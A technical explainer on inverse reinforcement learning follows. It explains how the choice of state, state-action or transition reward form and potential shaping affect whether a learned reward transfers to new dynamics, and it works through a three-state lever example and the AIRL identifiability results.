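# Choosing between state, state-action and transition rewards when a learned reward must transfer

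## Three ways to write a reward function

In reinforcement learning, a reward function assigns a number to each step, and an agent (the program or person making the decisions) aims for a high total. Engineers sometimes write this function by hand. For tasks such as driving, where it is hard to write down everything that matters, they often learn it from demonstrations of good behavior or from people's judgments about which of two attempts went better. Before learning starts, someone has to decide whether the reward may depend on the situation alone, on the situation and the action, or on the whole step, including the situation that follows. In an unchanging environment, several of these forms can often explain the same behavior equally well. They can lead to different behavior when the learned reward is used in an environment where the same actions have different effects.

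### States, values and policies

The usual model of such a problem is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function and a transition kernel T(s'|s,a), which gives the probability of reaching next state s' after action a in state s. Researchers also call the kernel the dynamics. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, so that a sequence of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ adds up to a return of

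r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. V(s) is the expected return from state s onward under a policy, and Q(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s first and following the policy afterwards. One equation ties them together:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σₛ' T(s'|s,a) V(s')

The first term on the right is the immediate reward. The second is the expected value of the next state, discounted by one step.

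An agent that simply maximizes Q takes a best action every time, so a record of its choices shows which action won and hides the margin. Work on learning rewards therefore usually assumes an entropy-regularized policy. On top of the reward, the agent earns a bonus of λ times the entropy of its action probabilities, a measure of how evenly it spreads its choices. With the bonus counted into V and Q, the best policy and its value are

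π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/λ) / Σₐ' exp(Q(s,a')/λ)

V(s) = λ log Σₐ' exp(Q(s,a')/λ)

V is now a soft maximum of the Q values. A large λ makes the action probabilities more even, and as λ approaches zero, the policy approaches plain maximization.

This model is sensible even if people don't seek out randomness. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) explains that the bonus lets the model treat a demonstrator's poor choices as random mistakes, so that no demonstration is impossible under the model. Economists derive the same formula by assuming that the agent always picks the best option, but that each option carries a random shock that the agent sees but the observer does not. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) proves that the two models give the same policy under a suitable distribution of shocks, and that no record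 of states and actions can distinguish them.

What matters here is a consequence of the formula. For two actions a and b at the same state,

Q(s,a) − Q(s,b) = λ log( π(a|s) / π(b|s) )

so choice frequencies measure the gap between Q values. They do not show how much of the gap comes from the reward now and how much from the worth of the next state.

### Inferring a reward and moving it elsewhere

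Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behavior. Kang's examples include an economist who watches workers choose between job offers, a health researcher who wants to quantify the trade-offs behind physicians' treatment decisions, and an engineer with recordings of expert helicopter pilots. Each has a record of decisions but can't observe the reward directly.

With a long enough log, we can estimate π by counting how often each action follows each state, and T by counting how often each next state follows each state and action. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, therefore take π, T, γ and λ as known exactly and ask which rewards could have produced π. More data from the same environment can't resolve any ambiguity that remains under these assumptions. Some of that ambiguity is harmless, because adding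 the same number to the reward everywhere never changes the policy. The reward can therefore be identified at best up to a constant.

The policy π is enough to reproduce the behavior in place, but it is tied to the kernel under which the agent followed it. If the road to the left of a junction closes, a driver's habit of turning left there is no longer useful, but knowing the driver's destination still is. Transfer here means that optimizing the learned reward under a new kernel gives behavior that is optimal for the true reward there. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call a reward "disentangled" when this holds for every kernel in some set. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, measure how far a learned reward falls short of this. For each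 kernel, they take the policy that is optimal for the learned reward, score it with the true reward, and subtract that score from the best attainable one. The transfer error is the largest difference over all the kernels.

### What the reward may depend on

A state-only reward r(s) depends only on the state. A state-action reward r(s,a) may also depend on the action, so it can include the fuel an action burns, for example. A transition reward r(s,a,s') may depend on the next state as well. Each broader form includes the narrower ones, so a state-only reward is a state-action reward that ignores the action.

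A state-only reward can make one action better than another only through the states the actions lead to. A state-action reward can distinguish two actions even if they lead to the same state, and a transition reward can favor or penalize one particular outcome of one particular action. *From Optimal Actions to World Models* (Batra, 2026) compares the three forms in this way for the reverse problem of inferring the transition kernel from the optimal actions for every reward of a given form.

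Authors use different forms by default. Gleave and Toyer define the decision process with r(s,a,s'), Cao and colleagues use r(s,a), and the main transfer theorem of Fu and colleagues assumes a true reward of the form r(s). The difference is mostly a formality when someone is specifying a task. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that a task with transition rewards can be rewritten as an equivalent task with a narrower reward form by adding auxiliary states. This equivalence can fail when the reward is learned from data, because the data may contain nothing about the auxiliary states. Choosing r(s) then means assuming that the true reward depends on neither the action nor the next state.

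So long as the kernel stays fixed, the step from r(s,a) to r(s,a,s') adds nothing. Putting a transition reward into the equation for Q gives

Q(s,a) = Σₛ' T(s'|s,a) [ r(s,a,s') + γV(s') ] = r̄(s,a) + γ Σₛ' T(s'|s,a) V(s')

where

r̄(s,a) = Σₛ' T(s'|s,a) r(s,a,s')

is the average of the reward over next states. Only r̄ enters Q, and only Q enters the policy, so the agent behaves exactly as it would with the state-action reward r̄. This is why Cao and colleagues remark that for a fixed decision process the wider form "adds no generality".

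But the average depends on the transition kernel. Suppose a delivery robot earns +1 for crossing a ramp and −10 for sliding off, and that it slides off a wet ramp 5% of the time. The average reward for attempting the crossing is 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.45. On an icy ramp, where it slides off 30% of the time, the same transition reward averages 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 10 = −2.3. A learner that stored 0.45 as the state-action reward for crossing would still use that value on the icy ramp, where the correct value is −2.3. Batra notes that, in general, one transition reward may induce different state-action rewards under different kernels. Using a transition reward instead of a state-action reward therefore matters only when the kernel changes.

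One kind of transition reward is less of an extension than it looks. Some designers pay the reward for a state when the agent arrives there, as r(s'), and others when it acts from there, as r(s). Averaged over next states, the arrival version varies with the action and so resembles a taste for certain actions. But along any path s₀, s₁, s₂, …

r(s₁) + γr(s₂) + γ²r(s₃) + … = (1/γ) [ r(s₀) + γr(s₁) + γ²r(s₂) + … ] − r(s₀)/γ

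The bracketed term is the return from the state reward r(s). The last term depends only on the starting state, which the policy can't change, so an arrival reward r(s') is equivalent to the state reward r(s)/γ for any transition kernel. (The two differ by potential shaping, which the next section covers.) Both count as state-only from here on. The factor 1/γ still matters for an entropy-regularized policy, because larger rewards make the agent favor high-value actions more strongly.

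### The three-state example

A small problem, adapted from the appendix to the paper by Fu and colleagues, shows why the choice matters. It has three states, S, A and B. From S, action a always leads to A and action b always leads to B. A and B each have a single action, which leads back to S.

Fu and colleagues set γ = 1, which lets the total reward grow without limit. Here γ = 0.9 and λ = 1, so every quantity is finite. An observer who watches the agent for as long as she likes finds that it pulls lever a on about 86% of its visits to S. There are two possible explanations for this.

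According to the state explanation, the agent likes being in A and dislikes being in B, so the reward is +1 in A, −1 in B and 0 in S. According to the action explanation, the agent likes pulling lever a, dislikes pulling lever b and is indifferent to the rooms, so the reward is +0.9 for action a at S, −0.9 for action b at S and 0 otherwise.

Take the state explanation first. A has only one action, so there is no choice to make there and V(A) = 1 + 0.9·V(S). In the same way V(B) = −1 + 0.9·V(S). The two rooms differ in value by 2, the agent enters one of them a step after choosing, and so

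Q(S,a) − Q(S,b) = 0.9 × [V(A) − V(B)] = 0.9 × 2 = 1.8

Under the action explanation, V(A) and V(B) are equal, so the gap is just the difference in immediate rewards, 0.9 − (−0.9) = 1.8. Under both explanations, the probability of action a is therefore 1/(1 + exp(−1.8)), or about 0.86. The action rewards have magnitude 0.9 rather than 1 because they come one step earlier than the rewards for being in the rooms.

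| | State explanation | Action explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Reward in A / in B | +1 / −1 | 0 / 0 |
| Reward for a / for b at S | 0 / 0 | +0.9 / −0.9 |
| V(S) | 5.54 | 5.54 |
| V(A) / V(B) | 5.99 / 3.99 | 4.99 / 4.99 |
| Probability of a, original kernel | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Probability of a, destinations swapped | 0.14 | 0.86 |

The values of A and B differ between the two accounts, but the observer never sees V. Under either account, she would expect about 858,000 pulls of lever a in a million visits to S.

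Now someone rewires the levers so that a leads to B and b leads to A. If the reward depends on the rooms, the gap of 1.8 reverses and the agent should switch to b, but if it depends on the levers, a is still the better choice. An observer who picked the wrong account will build an agent that pulls the wrong lever on 86% of its visits. Starting from S, a policy that suits the true reward earns an expected discounted reward of 3.39, while the policy from the wrong account earns −3.39. The transfer error is about 6.79 in the measure that Villin and colleagues use, carried over to this discounted problem. It is the same whichever account is true, so there is no reason on this measure to treat either mistake as safer.

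Nor are these the only two candidates. A theorem of Cao and colleagues says that an observer may assign any values v(s) to the states, and there will be exactly one state-action reward that yields both those values and the observed policy:

r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σₛ' T(s'|s,a) v(s')

Putting the table's two columns of values into this formula returns the state explanation and the action explanation. A state-action reward for this problem has four numbers, one for each available pair of state and action. The observed behavior fixes one quantity, the preference for a over b at S, and leaves three numbers free, one for each state. For instance, splitting the credit evenly between rooms and levers gives ±0.5 for the rooms and ±0.45 for the levers. That reward also produces a gap of 1.8 under the original wiring, but after the swap its two halves cancel and the agent pulls each lever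 half the time.

The form of the reward determines which members of this family a learner can represent. A learner that can only use r(s) cannot represent a preference between levers, because both actions at S share the value r(S). Every state-only reward that fits the observations must satisfy r(A) − r(B) = 2, and therefore makes b the better action after the swap. A learner that can use r(s,a) can represent the state explanation, the action explanation and all the mixtures, and all of these fit the observations. Which one it learns will depend on some other feature of the method, perhaps a penalty on large rewards or the point from which training started, and nobody may have intended that effect.

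The two accounts become even closer if the agent is rewarded for entering the room instead of for being in it. By the arrival rule above, +1 for being in A is equivalent to +0.9 for arriving in A. Both accounts then give the agent 0.9 at the same instant, one for pulling a and the other for reaching A, which are a single event under the original wiring. This leaves open which account the form of a learned reward should favor, and why.

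## How potential shaping appears in each form

The state explanation and the action explanation fit the same behavior because they differ by a particular kind of term. Researchers first studied this term as a way to speed up learning. When the only reward arrives at the end of a long task, a learning agent gets little feedback, so designers add small rewards for progress along the way. These added rewards can backfire. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, recounts the standard example, in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for progress while it learned to ride a bicycle to a goal. The agent rode in circles, collecting the reward repeatedly without reaching the goal.

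### The shaping theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a kind of payment that cannot go wrong in this way. Take any function Φ that gives each state a number, called its potential. To the reward for a step from s to s', add

γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

The agent gains when it moves to a state of higher potential and pays when it moves back down. This is potential shaping, and it leaves the optimal policies unchanged whatever Φ is. To see why, add up the extra terms along the first n steps of any path:

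[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the two cancel. If Φ is bounded, γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks to zero as the path goes on, so the extra terms add up to −Φ(s₀). The agent cannot change its starting state, so it can do nothing about this amount. Marking the shaped quantities with a hat,

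Q̂(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Φ(s)

V̂(s) = V(s) − Φ(s)

Potential shaping subtracts Φ(s) from the value of every action at s. The best action and the gaps between action values stay the same, so the entropy-regularized policy does not change either. In the bicycle example, a rider who circles back to the starting point gains no net shaping reward, apart from the effect of discounting.

This argument doesn't depend on the transition kernel, because the terms cancel along each path, however likely the path is. A reward shaped in this way therefore still leads to the right behavior after someone rewires the levers or ices the ramp, provided that γ stays the same. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Unless we assume something more about the decision process, any other change to the reward, apart from multiplying it by a positive number, can make a suboptimal policy look best.

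### A different discount factor, and episodes that end

Suppose a reward contains shaping for the discount factor γ, and someone later optimizes it with another factor γ'. The shaping term splits into two parts:

γΦ(s') − Φ(s) = [γ'Φ(s') − Φ(s)] + (γ − γ')Φ(s')

The bracket is proper potential shaping for the new factor, so it has no effect on the policy. What remains is a payment for arriving in s'. By the arrival rule, it is equivalent to a state reward of

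((γ − γ')/γ') Φ(s)

The agent behaves as if high-potential states carried extra reward when γ' is smaller than γ, and a penalty when γ' is larger. In the three-state example, let the true reward be +1 in A and −1 in B, and shape it with Φ(A) = 20, Φ(B) = −20 and Φ(S) = 0. At γ = 0.9 the shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged. At γ' = 0.99 the remainder adds about −1.82 to room A and +1.82 to room B. Room A is then worth −0.82 and room B +0.82, so the agent goes to room B, which is the wrong room under the true reward. Potentials of ±5 would have weakened the preference for A, but reversing it requires potentials beyond ±11.

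Episodes that end also need care, because the proof relied on γⁿΦ(sₙ) fading to zero over an endless path. If the episode stops in a terminal state after n steps, that term stays in the total as a bonus that depends on where and when the agent stopped. Suppose one exit gives a reward of 1 and leads to a terminal state with potential 0, while another gives no reward and leads to a terminal state with potential 2. With γ = 0.9, shaping adds 1.8 to the second exit's reward, so the agent takes that exit.

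The remedy is to set Φ to zero in every terminal state. If the agent stayed in a terminal state forever without reward, shaping would subtract (1 − γ)Φ at every step. The discounted sum of these subtractions is Φ, which exactly cancels the bonus. When the episode stops instead, nothing is subtracted and the bonus remains. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study tasks with a fixed number of steps and include the rule in their definition, so the potential may vary from step to step but is zero after the last one.

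### Absorbed shaping

A state-action reward has no place for s', so it cannot contain γΦ(s') as it stands. It can contain the average over next states under the kernel of the training environment:

r̂(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σₛ' T(s'|s,a) Φ(s') − Φ(s)

This is absorbed shaping. In the training environment it is as harmless as the original. Kang gives a short proof, which starts from the guess that the new values are V(s) − Φ(s) and puts them into the equation for Q:

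Q̂(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σₛ' T(s'|s,a) Φ(s') − Φ(s) + γ Σₛ' T(s'|s,a) [V(s') − Φ(s')] = Q(s,a) − Φ(s)

The two sums over Φ cancel. Lowering all the Q values at s by Φ(s) also lowers their soft maximum by Φ(s), so the guess was right and the policy does not change.

The cancellation works only if both sums use the same kernel. In the first sum, T is part of the learned reward and stays as it was during training. In the second, T describes the environment in which the agent is acting now. Under a new kernel T', the harmless amount would be γ Σₛ' T'(s'|s,a) Φ(s') − Φ(s). The learned reward differs from the harmless version by

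E(s,a) = γ Σₛ' [T(s'|s,a) − T'(s'|s,a)] Φ(s')

An agent that optimizes the absorbed reward under T' therefore behaves as if its reward were r + E. Fu and colleagues make this point for deterministic kernels, where E is γ times the difference in potential between the old destination and the new one. If the discount factor also changes to γ', the error E becomes Σₛ' [γT(s'|s,a) − γ'T'(s'|s,a)] Φ(s').

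In the three-state example, adding potential shaping to the state explanation gives exactly the action explanation when Φ(A) = 1, Φ(B) = −1 and Φ(S) = 0. The reward for lever a rises by 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and the reward for lever b falls by 0.9. The reward for being in A falls by 1 to 0, and the reward for being in B rises by 1 to 0. Subtracting each room's potential from its value under the state explanation gives its value under the action explanation, which is 5.99 − 1 = 4.99 for A and 3.99 + 1 = 4.99 for B.

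Suppose the true reward is the state explanation, and someone swaps the levers' destinations. The table compares three agents that maximize their return. One has the true reward alone, one has the true reward plus shaping of the form γΦ(s') − Φ(s), and one has the true reward plus absorbed shaping.

| | True reward | Shaping as a transition term | Absorbed shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward in A / in B | +1 / −1 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
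| Reward for a / for b at S, original kernel | 0 / 0 | +0.9 / −0.9 | +0.9 / −0.9 |
| Reward for a / for b at S, destinations swapped | 0 / 0 | −0.9 / +0.9 | +0.9 / −0.9 |
| Lever chosen after the swap | b | b | a |
| Room reached after the swap | A | A | B |
| True discounted return from S after the swap | +4.74 | +4.74 | −4.74 |

Before the swap, the two shaped rewards pay the same amount at every step the agent can take. Afterwards, the transition term looks up the potential of the room that the agent actually enters, so its payments change sign along with the destinations. The absorbed reward goes on paying 0.9 for lever a, although lever a now leads to the bad room. (The returns are larger than the 3.39 given earlier for the entropy-regularized agent, because these agents never pull the lever they think is worse.)

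The error formula gives the same answer. At lever a, E = 0.9 × [1 − (−1)] = 1.8, and at lever b, E = −1.8. Under the true reward, lever b is better by 1.8 after the swap. The error shifts the comparison by 3.6 in favor of lever a, which then looks better by 1.8.

A swap is an extreme change. In general, the size of E is at most γ times the share of probability that the new kernel moves to other states, times the difference between the highest and lowest potentials. Suppose that instead of being swapped, each lever leads to the wrong room with probability p. The true advantage of lever a over lever b is then 1.8 × (1 − 2p), but the absorbed reward still gives 1.8. An agent that simply maximizes makes no mistake until p passes one half. An entropy-regularized agent makes a smaller mistake at much lower values of p. At p = 0.25, it should pull lever a about 71% of the time, but with the absorbed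 reward it pulls it 86% of the time.

A learned transition reward is not necessarily safe, because the form r(s,a,s') can express both the harmless version of shaping and the absorbed version. Under the original wiring, lever a never leads to B, so the data contain no information about the reward for that event. Potential shaping would make it −0.9, and the absorbed version would make it +0.9. The two versions differ by next-state redistribution, and behavior in the training environment does not determine which one is learned.

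### Every state-action reward that fits a policy

Absorbed shaping turns out to be the only ambiguity in a state-action reward, if the policy is entropy-regularized and the observer knows T, γ and λ. This is the content of Theorem 1 of Cao and colleagues, whose formula generated the alternative explanations of the three-state example. Writing their arbitrary state values as v(s) = −Φ(s) makes the connection visible:

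r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + γ Σₛ' T(s'|s,a) Φ(s') − Φ(s)

Everything after the first term is absorbed shaping.

Every reward that fits has this form. The policy formula gives λ log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s). Writing Q as immediate reward plus discounted future value and solving for the reward gives the expression above, with Φ = −V.

The other half of the theorem is less obvious. Someone picks any numbers v(s), builds r from them, and needs to know that an agent with this reward really has the values v and the policy π. Let V be the agent's actual values and let g(s) = [V(s) − v(s)]/λ be the discrepancy. Substituting r into the soft maximum leaves

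exp g(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) exp( γ Σₛ' T(s'|s,a) g(s') )

Suppose the smallest value of g is m. At the state where g equals m, the right-hand side is an average of terms that are all at least exp(γm), so m ≥ γm. Since γ is below 1, m cannot be negative. The same argument at the state where g is largest shows that the largest value cannot be positive. So g is zero everywhere, V equals v, and π is the optimal policy.

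The count of free numbers in the three-state example generalizes to larger problems. With n states and k actions in each, the policy gives n(k − 1) independent constraints on nk unknowns, because the action probabilities in each state must sum to 1. This leaves n numbers free, however many actions the agent has. With 100 states and 5 actions, for example, 100 numbers stay free.

If two rewards fit the same policy, the λ log π terms cancel in their difference, leaving absorbed shaping. Kang credits an equivalent result to Magnac and Thesmar, who proved it in 2002 for the version of the model used in economics.

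Ng and colleagues also identified shaping as the only safe change, but their claim covers a different case. They consider an agent that maximizes reward, and they ask which changes preserve its optimal behavior when we know nothing about the environment. In one known environment, many other changes preserve it too, and Skalse and colleagues characterize the full set of changes that preserve the optimal policies in a given task. For instance, raising the reward for lever a from 0.9 to 5 leaves a as the best lever, so a maximizing agent behaves the same. An entropy-regularized agent would pull lever a more often, and the observer would notice. The entropy assumption therefore narrows the ambiguity to shaping, but this is justified only if the demonstrator's mistakes follow the assumed formula.

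Cao and colleagues prove their theorem for finitely many states and actions, so it does not cover a robot arm with continuous joint angles and torques. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extend the result to very general state and action spaces, for tasks with a fixed number of steps. They show that two rewards produce the same distribution over paths exactly when they differ only by absorbed shaping and arbitrary changes on events with probability zero. These events are the same for every reward, because an entropy-regularized policy never rules out an action completely.

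Some of these exceptions are trivial, such as a different reward for a single torque in a continuous range. Others could matter for transfer. For example, if a room is behind a locked door in the training environment, the agent reaches it with probability zero and the reward there can be anything, but the door may be open under a new transition kernel.

The paper's description of shaping also explains why it is invisible. Absorbed shaping terms are exactly the rewards that, taken alone, give all actions at a given state the same long-run value under every policy. An agent with only such a reward would have no reason to prefer one action to another.

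### The advantage function as a learned reward

Faced with 100 free numbers, a learning algorithm still has to return something. One natural algorithm always returns the same member of the set, and for transfer it is a poor one. Fu and colleagues describe it as a first version of adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL). The method trains a classifier, called a discriminator, to tell the demonstrator's choices from those of a learning agent. The discriminator contains a function f(s,a), which is meant to become the reward, and it computes the probability that a choice came from the demonstrator as

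D(s,a) = exp f(s,a) / ( exp f(s,a) + π(a|s) )

where π is the learning agent's current policy. The agent then trains on the reward log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f(s,a) − log π(a|s). Averaged over the agent's choices, the second part is the entropy bonus with λ = 1, so the agent is optimizing f in the usual entropy-regularized way. The two steps alternate until the agent behaves just like the demonstrator. At that point the best discriminator can only guess, so D = 1/2 everywhere. This requires exp f(s,a) = π(a|s), and therefore

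f(s,a) = log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

The right-hand side is the advantage function, which is the value of an action minus the value of the state it is taken in. Setting v = 0 in every state in Cao and colleagues' formula gives this function. It is also the true reward after absorbed shaping with Φ = V. In the three-state example, it is −0.15 for lever a, −1.95 for lever b and 0 in both rooms.

This reward contains only the policy. Suppose we optimize log π under a new kernel, again with λ = 1. If every state has value zero, then Q(s,a) = log π(a|s), and the soft maximum of these numbers is log Σₐ π(a|s) = log 1 = 0. Zero values are therefore the solution under any kernel, and the optimal policy is always the old one. After the levers swap destinations, the agent will still pull lever a 86% of the time, and a driver with such a reward would keep turning left into the closed road. Schlaginhaufen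 and Kamgarpour call such a reward myopic, since an agent that optimizes it gains nothing by looking ahead. Fu and colleagues call it entangled, because its value for each action depends on what the optimal policy did in the training environment.

The advantage is a reward that correctly explains the data, so an algorithm that returns it has not failed, and running it for longer would not produce a different reward. Cao and colleagues find a similar assumption in a widely used model of demonstrations, in which the probability of a path grows with the exponential of its summed rewards. They argue that this model implicitly treats the demonstrator as myopic.

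Fu and colleagues respond by giving the shaping a place of its own. In the final version of AIRL, f is the sum of a reward term g and a shaping term γh(s') − h(s), and the learner keeps only g for later use. The hope is that h will take up all the shaping. But the split alone does not achieve this if g may depend on the action. Kang points out that in a deterministic environment, where T(s,a) denotes the single next state, any function h at all can be paired with

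g(s,a) = log π(a|s) − γh(T(s,a)) + h(s)

and the sum f will be the same. If h happens to be zero, g is the advantage function again. For the split to mean anything, g needs a narrower form.

### Shaping inside a state-only reward

A state-only reward r(s) can represent only some potential shaping. Of the two terms in absorbed shaping, −Φ(s) depends only on the state, so it always fits into r(s). The other term, γ Σₛ' T(s'|s,a) Φ(s'), depends on the action through the transition kernel, so it fits only if the expected potential of the next state is the same for every action available at s. If the true reward is state-only, another state-only reward can therefore produce the same entropy-regularized policy only if the two differ by shaping whose potential meets this condition at every state.

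At S in the three-state example, lever a leads to potential Φ(A) and lever b to potential Φ(B), so the condition is Φ(A) = Φ(B). This rules out the potential that turned the state explanation into the action explanation. Swapping the levers then causes no error, because E at S is ±γ[Φ(A) − Φ(B)]. The condition holds automatically at A and B, where the agent has only one action, so Φ(S) can still differ from the potential the two rooms share. For example, with Φ(S) = 0 and Φ(A) = Φ(B) = 1, the rewards 0, +1 and −1 for S, A and B become 0.9, 0 and −2, and the agent behaves as before under the original kernel.

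Random transitions can also allow potential shaping in a state-only reward. Suppose one action leads to a state with potential 0, while another leads with equal probability to a state with potential 1 or −1. Both actions have the same expected next potential even though the states' potentials differ, so the shaping can go undetected. In a deterministic environment, the linked-states condition is enough to rule out every non-constant potential.

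## When a state-only reward can be recovered

If an agent prefers room A, a learner restricted to r(s) cannot mistake this for a preference for lever a. The learner can still return a wrong reward if some non-constant potential has the same expected next value under every action. Fu and colleagues give conditions meant to exclude this case, and their result is the main theoretical argument for choosing the state-only form.

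### The argument and its premises

Theorem 5.1 in the AIRL paper applies when the true reward r depends only on the state, the learner can return only rewards of the form r(s), and the training environment meets the linked-states condition, which requires its transitions to be varied enough. Under these conditions, if a learned reward r' gives the same entropy-regularized policy as r in the training environment, it also does so under every other transition kernel.

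The proof uses the fact that two rewards with the same policy differ by absorbed shaping. For some function f of the state, and for every action a,

r'(s) − r(s) = γ Σₛ' T(s'|s,a) f(s') − f(s)

The left side contains no action, so the expected value of f at the next state must be the same for every action. If only constant functions have this property, then f is a constant c and r'(s) = r(s) − (1 − γ)c, which means the learner has found the true reward up to a constant.

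Each premise in this proof addresses a different problem. If the true reward included a penalty for actions, there might be no r'(s) that fits the behavior. If the learner could return r'(s,a), the left side could vary with the action, and any f would satisfy the equation. The condition on the environment handles the ambiguity that remains among state-only rewards. The theorem also assumes that the learner reproduces the demonstrator's policy exactly, which a finite set of demonstrations never guarantees.

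The leftover constant is harmless only if the agent can't change how long it receives the constant. Suppose a goal state gives a reward of 5 and ends the episode, every other state gives 0, and γ = 0.9. If the learned reward is 1 higher in every state, an agent one step from the goal gets a return of 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4 by going there and 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10 by staying away forever. To keep the constant harmless, the designer has to treat the time after the episode as a state the agent stays in forever, and add the constant there too.

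### Linked states

Two states are linked if both can be reached in one step from the same state. If A is linked to B and B to C, then A is also linked to C. The linked-states condition requires every state to be linked to every other.

In a deterministic environment, if one action at s leads to x and another leads to y, the expected next values of f are f(x) and f(y), so the two must be equal. When chains of such links connect all the states, f is constant. An engineer with a complete log of transitions can check this condition in one pass. For each state, she groups all the states that follow it, and she merges any groups that share a member. The condition holds if one group ends up containing every state.

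The three-state example fails this check. S leads to A and B, which form one group. A and B lead only to S, which forms another. Whatever the agent does, it spends every second step in S, so its choices give no information about how good S is compared with A and B. We can add any number to the reward in S, and a different number to the rewards in both A and B, without changing the behavior.

In the state explanation, the rewards are 0 in S, +1 in A and −1 in B. Adding 5 in S and subtracting 4.5 in rooms A and B changes them to +5, −3.5 and −5.5. Now suppose someone adds a third action at S that lets the agent stay there.

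| | True reward | Altered reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reward in S / A / B | 0 / +1 / −1 | +5 / −3.5 / −5.5 |
| Probability of lever a, no stay action | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Return from S, visiting A again and again | 4.74 | 9.74 |
| Return from S, staying forever | 0 | 50 |
| Probability of staying, entropy-regularized agent | 0.43 | over 0.999 |

Under the true reward, an optimal agent goes to A. Under the altered reward it never leaves S, because staying there forever is worth 50 and visiting A repeatedly is worth only about 9.7. Much smaller changes have the same effect. If we add x to S and subtract 0.9x from the rooms, staying becomes the better plan once x exceeds about 0.53.

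The behavior determines only the difference r(A) − r(B) = 2, so a learner that penalizes the sum of squared rewards will return 0 for S, +1 for A and −1 for B, however high or low the true rewards in A and B are. If the true rewards were 0 in S, −1 in A and −3 in B, the agent should stay in S once staying is possible, but the learned rewards would send it to A.

If the levers are only swapped, the agent still alternates between S and a room, so the unknown level of S still has no effect. A reward can therefore transfer to some new kernels even though the data do not identify it up to a constant. The stay action makes the unknown level matter because it lets the agent control how much time it spends in S, which it could not do during training.

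The same action would have removed the ambiguity if it had been available from the start, because S would then lead to S, A and B, linking all three states. The observer would have seen the agent stay on 43% of its visits to S under the true reward and almost every time under the altered one (last row of the table).

Larger environments can fail in the same way. Suppose a robot on a grid must move one cell up, down, left or right at every step, and the cells are colored like a chessboard. Each move changes the color of the robot's cell, so white cells are linked only to white cells and black cells only to black ones. The robot's behavior therefore doesn't determine the reward level of the white cells relative to the black cells. If the robot can bump into a wall and stay in place, even at a single cell, that cell is linked to its neighbors and the two groups merge. More generally, Fu and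 colleagues suggest adding a transition from every state to itself in an environment where the agent can get from any state to any other.

Cao and colleagues describe the general pattern behind such failures. Suppose there are two groups of states, and the agent enters the second exactly when it has just left the first. Adding c to the reward in the first group and subtracting c/γ in the second then changes neither the values in the first group nor the behavior. (A state in both groups gets both changes.) The three-state example and the chessboard grid are both periodic in this sense.

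A state's reward also cannot be recovered if no transition leads to that state. For example, a delivery robot may start each run from a loading dock that it can never return to. It collects the dock's reward once at the start whatever it does, so its behavior is consistent with any value for that reward. The value starts to matter if a new transition kernel allows the robot to return. Kang therefore states separately that every state must occur as a next state, which is only implicit in the original definition.

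### What AIRL's two terms converge to

The theorem concerns any method that finds a state-only reward. AIRL searches for one by letting the reward term g in its discriminator depend on the state alone, so that

f(s,a,s') = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s)

As in the earlier version of the method, training ideally ends with f equal to the advantage, log π(a|s). If the true reward is state-only and action a leads from s to a single next state s', the advantage is

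Q(s,a) − V(s) = r(s) + γV(s') − V(s)

This has the same shape as f, which suggests that g should match r and h should match V. To see when they must, let Δ(s) = h(s) − V(s). Setting the two expressions equal gives

g(s) − r(s) − Δ(s) + γΔ(s') = 0

for every transition the environment allows. With s held fixed, only the last term can vary with the next state, so all the next states of s must have the same Δ. If all states are linked, Δ is a single constant c. In Kang's version of the result, which spells out the constants, the two terms converge to

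h(s) = V(s) + c

g(s) = r(s) + (1 − γ)c

In the three-state example with a stay action, V is about 8.48 in S, 8.64 in A and 6.64 in B. If training ends with h(S) = 0, then c is −8.48 and g is about −0.85 in S, 0.15 in A and −1.85 in B. Each value of g is about 0.85 below the true reward, which is 0 in S, +1 in A and −1 in B. Without the stay action, training could equally end with g equal to +5 in S, −3.5 in A and −5.5 in B, because the shaping term h would adjust to keep f the same on every transition.

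In practice, training may not reach the ideal end point, where the learning agent matches the demonstrator. Kang notes that until it does, f reflects the current competition between the agent and the discriminator, and splitting f into g and h does not yield the true reward. Fu and colleagues report a practical version of this problem. Late in training, the discriminator receives mostly examples of good behavior and can lose the signals that guided a worse agent earlier. This makes the final reward hard to optimize from scratch, so they also train the discriminator on samples from the previous 20 rounds.

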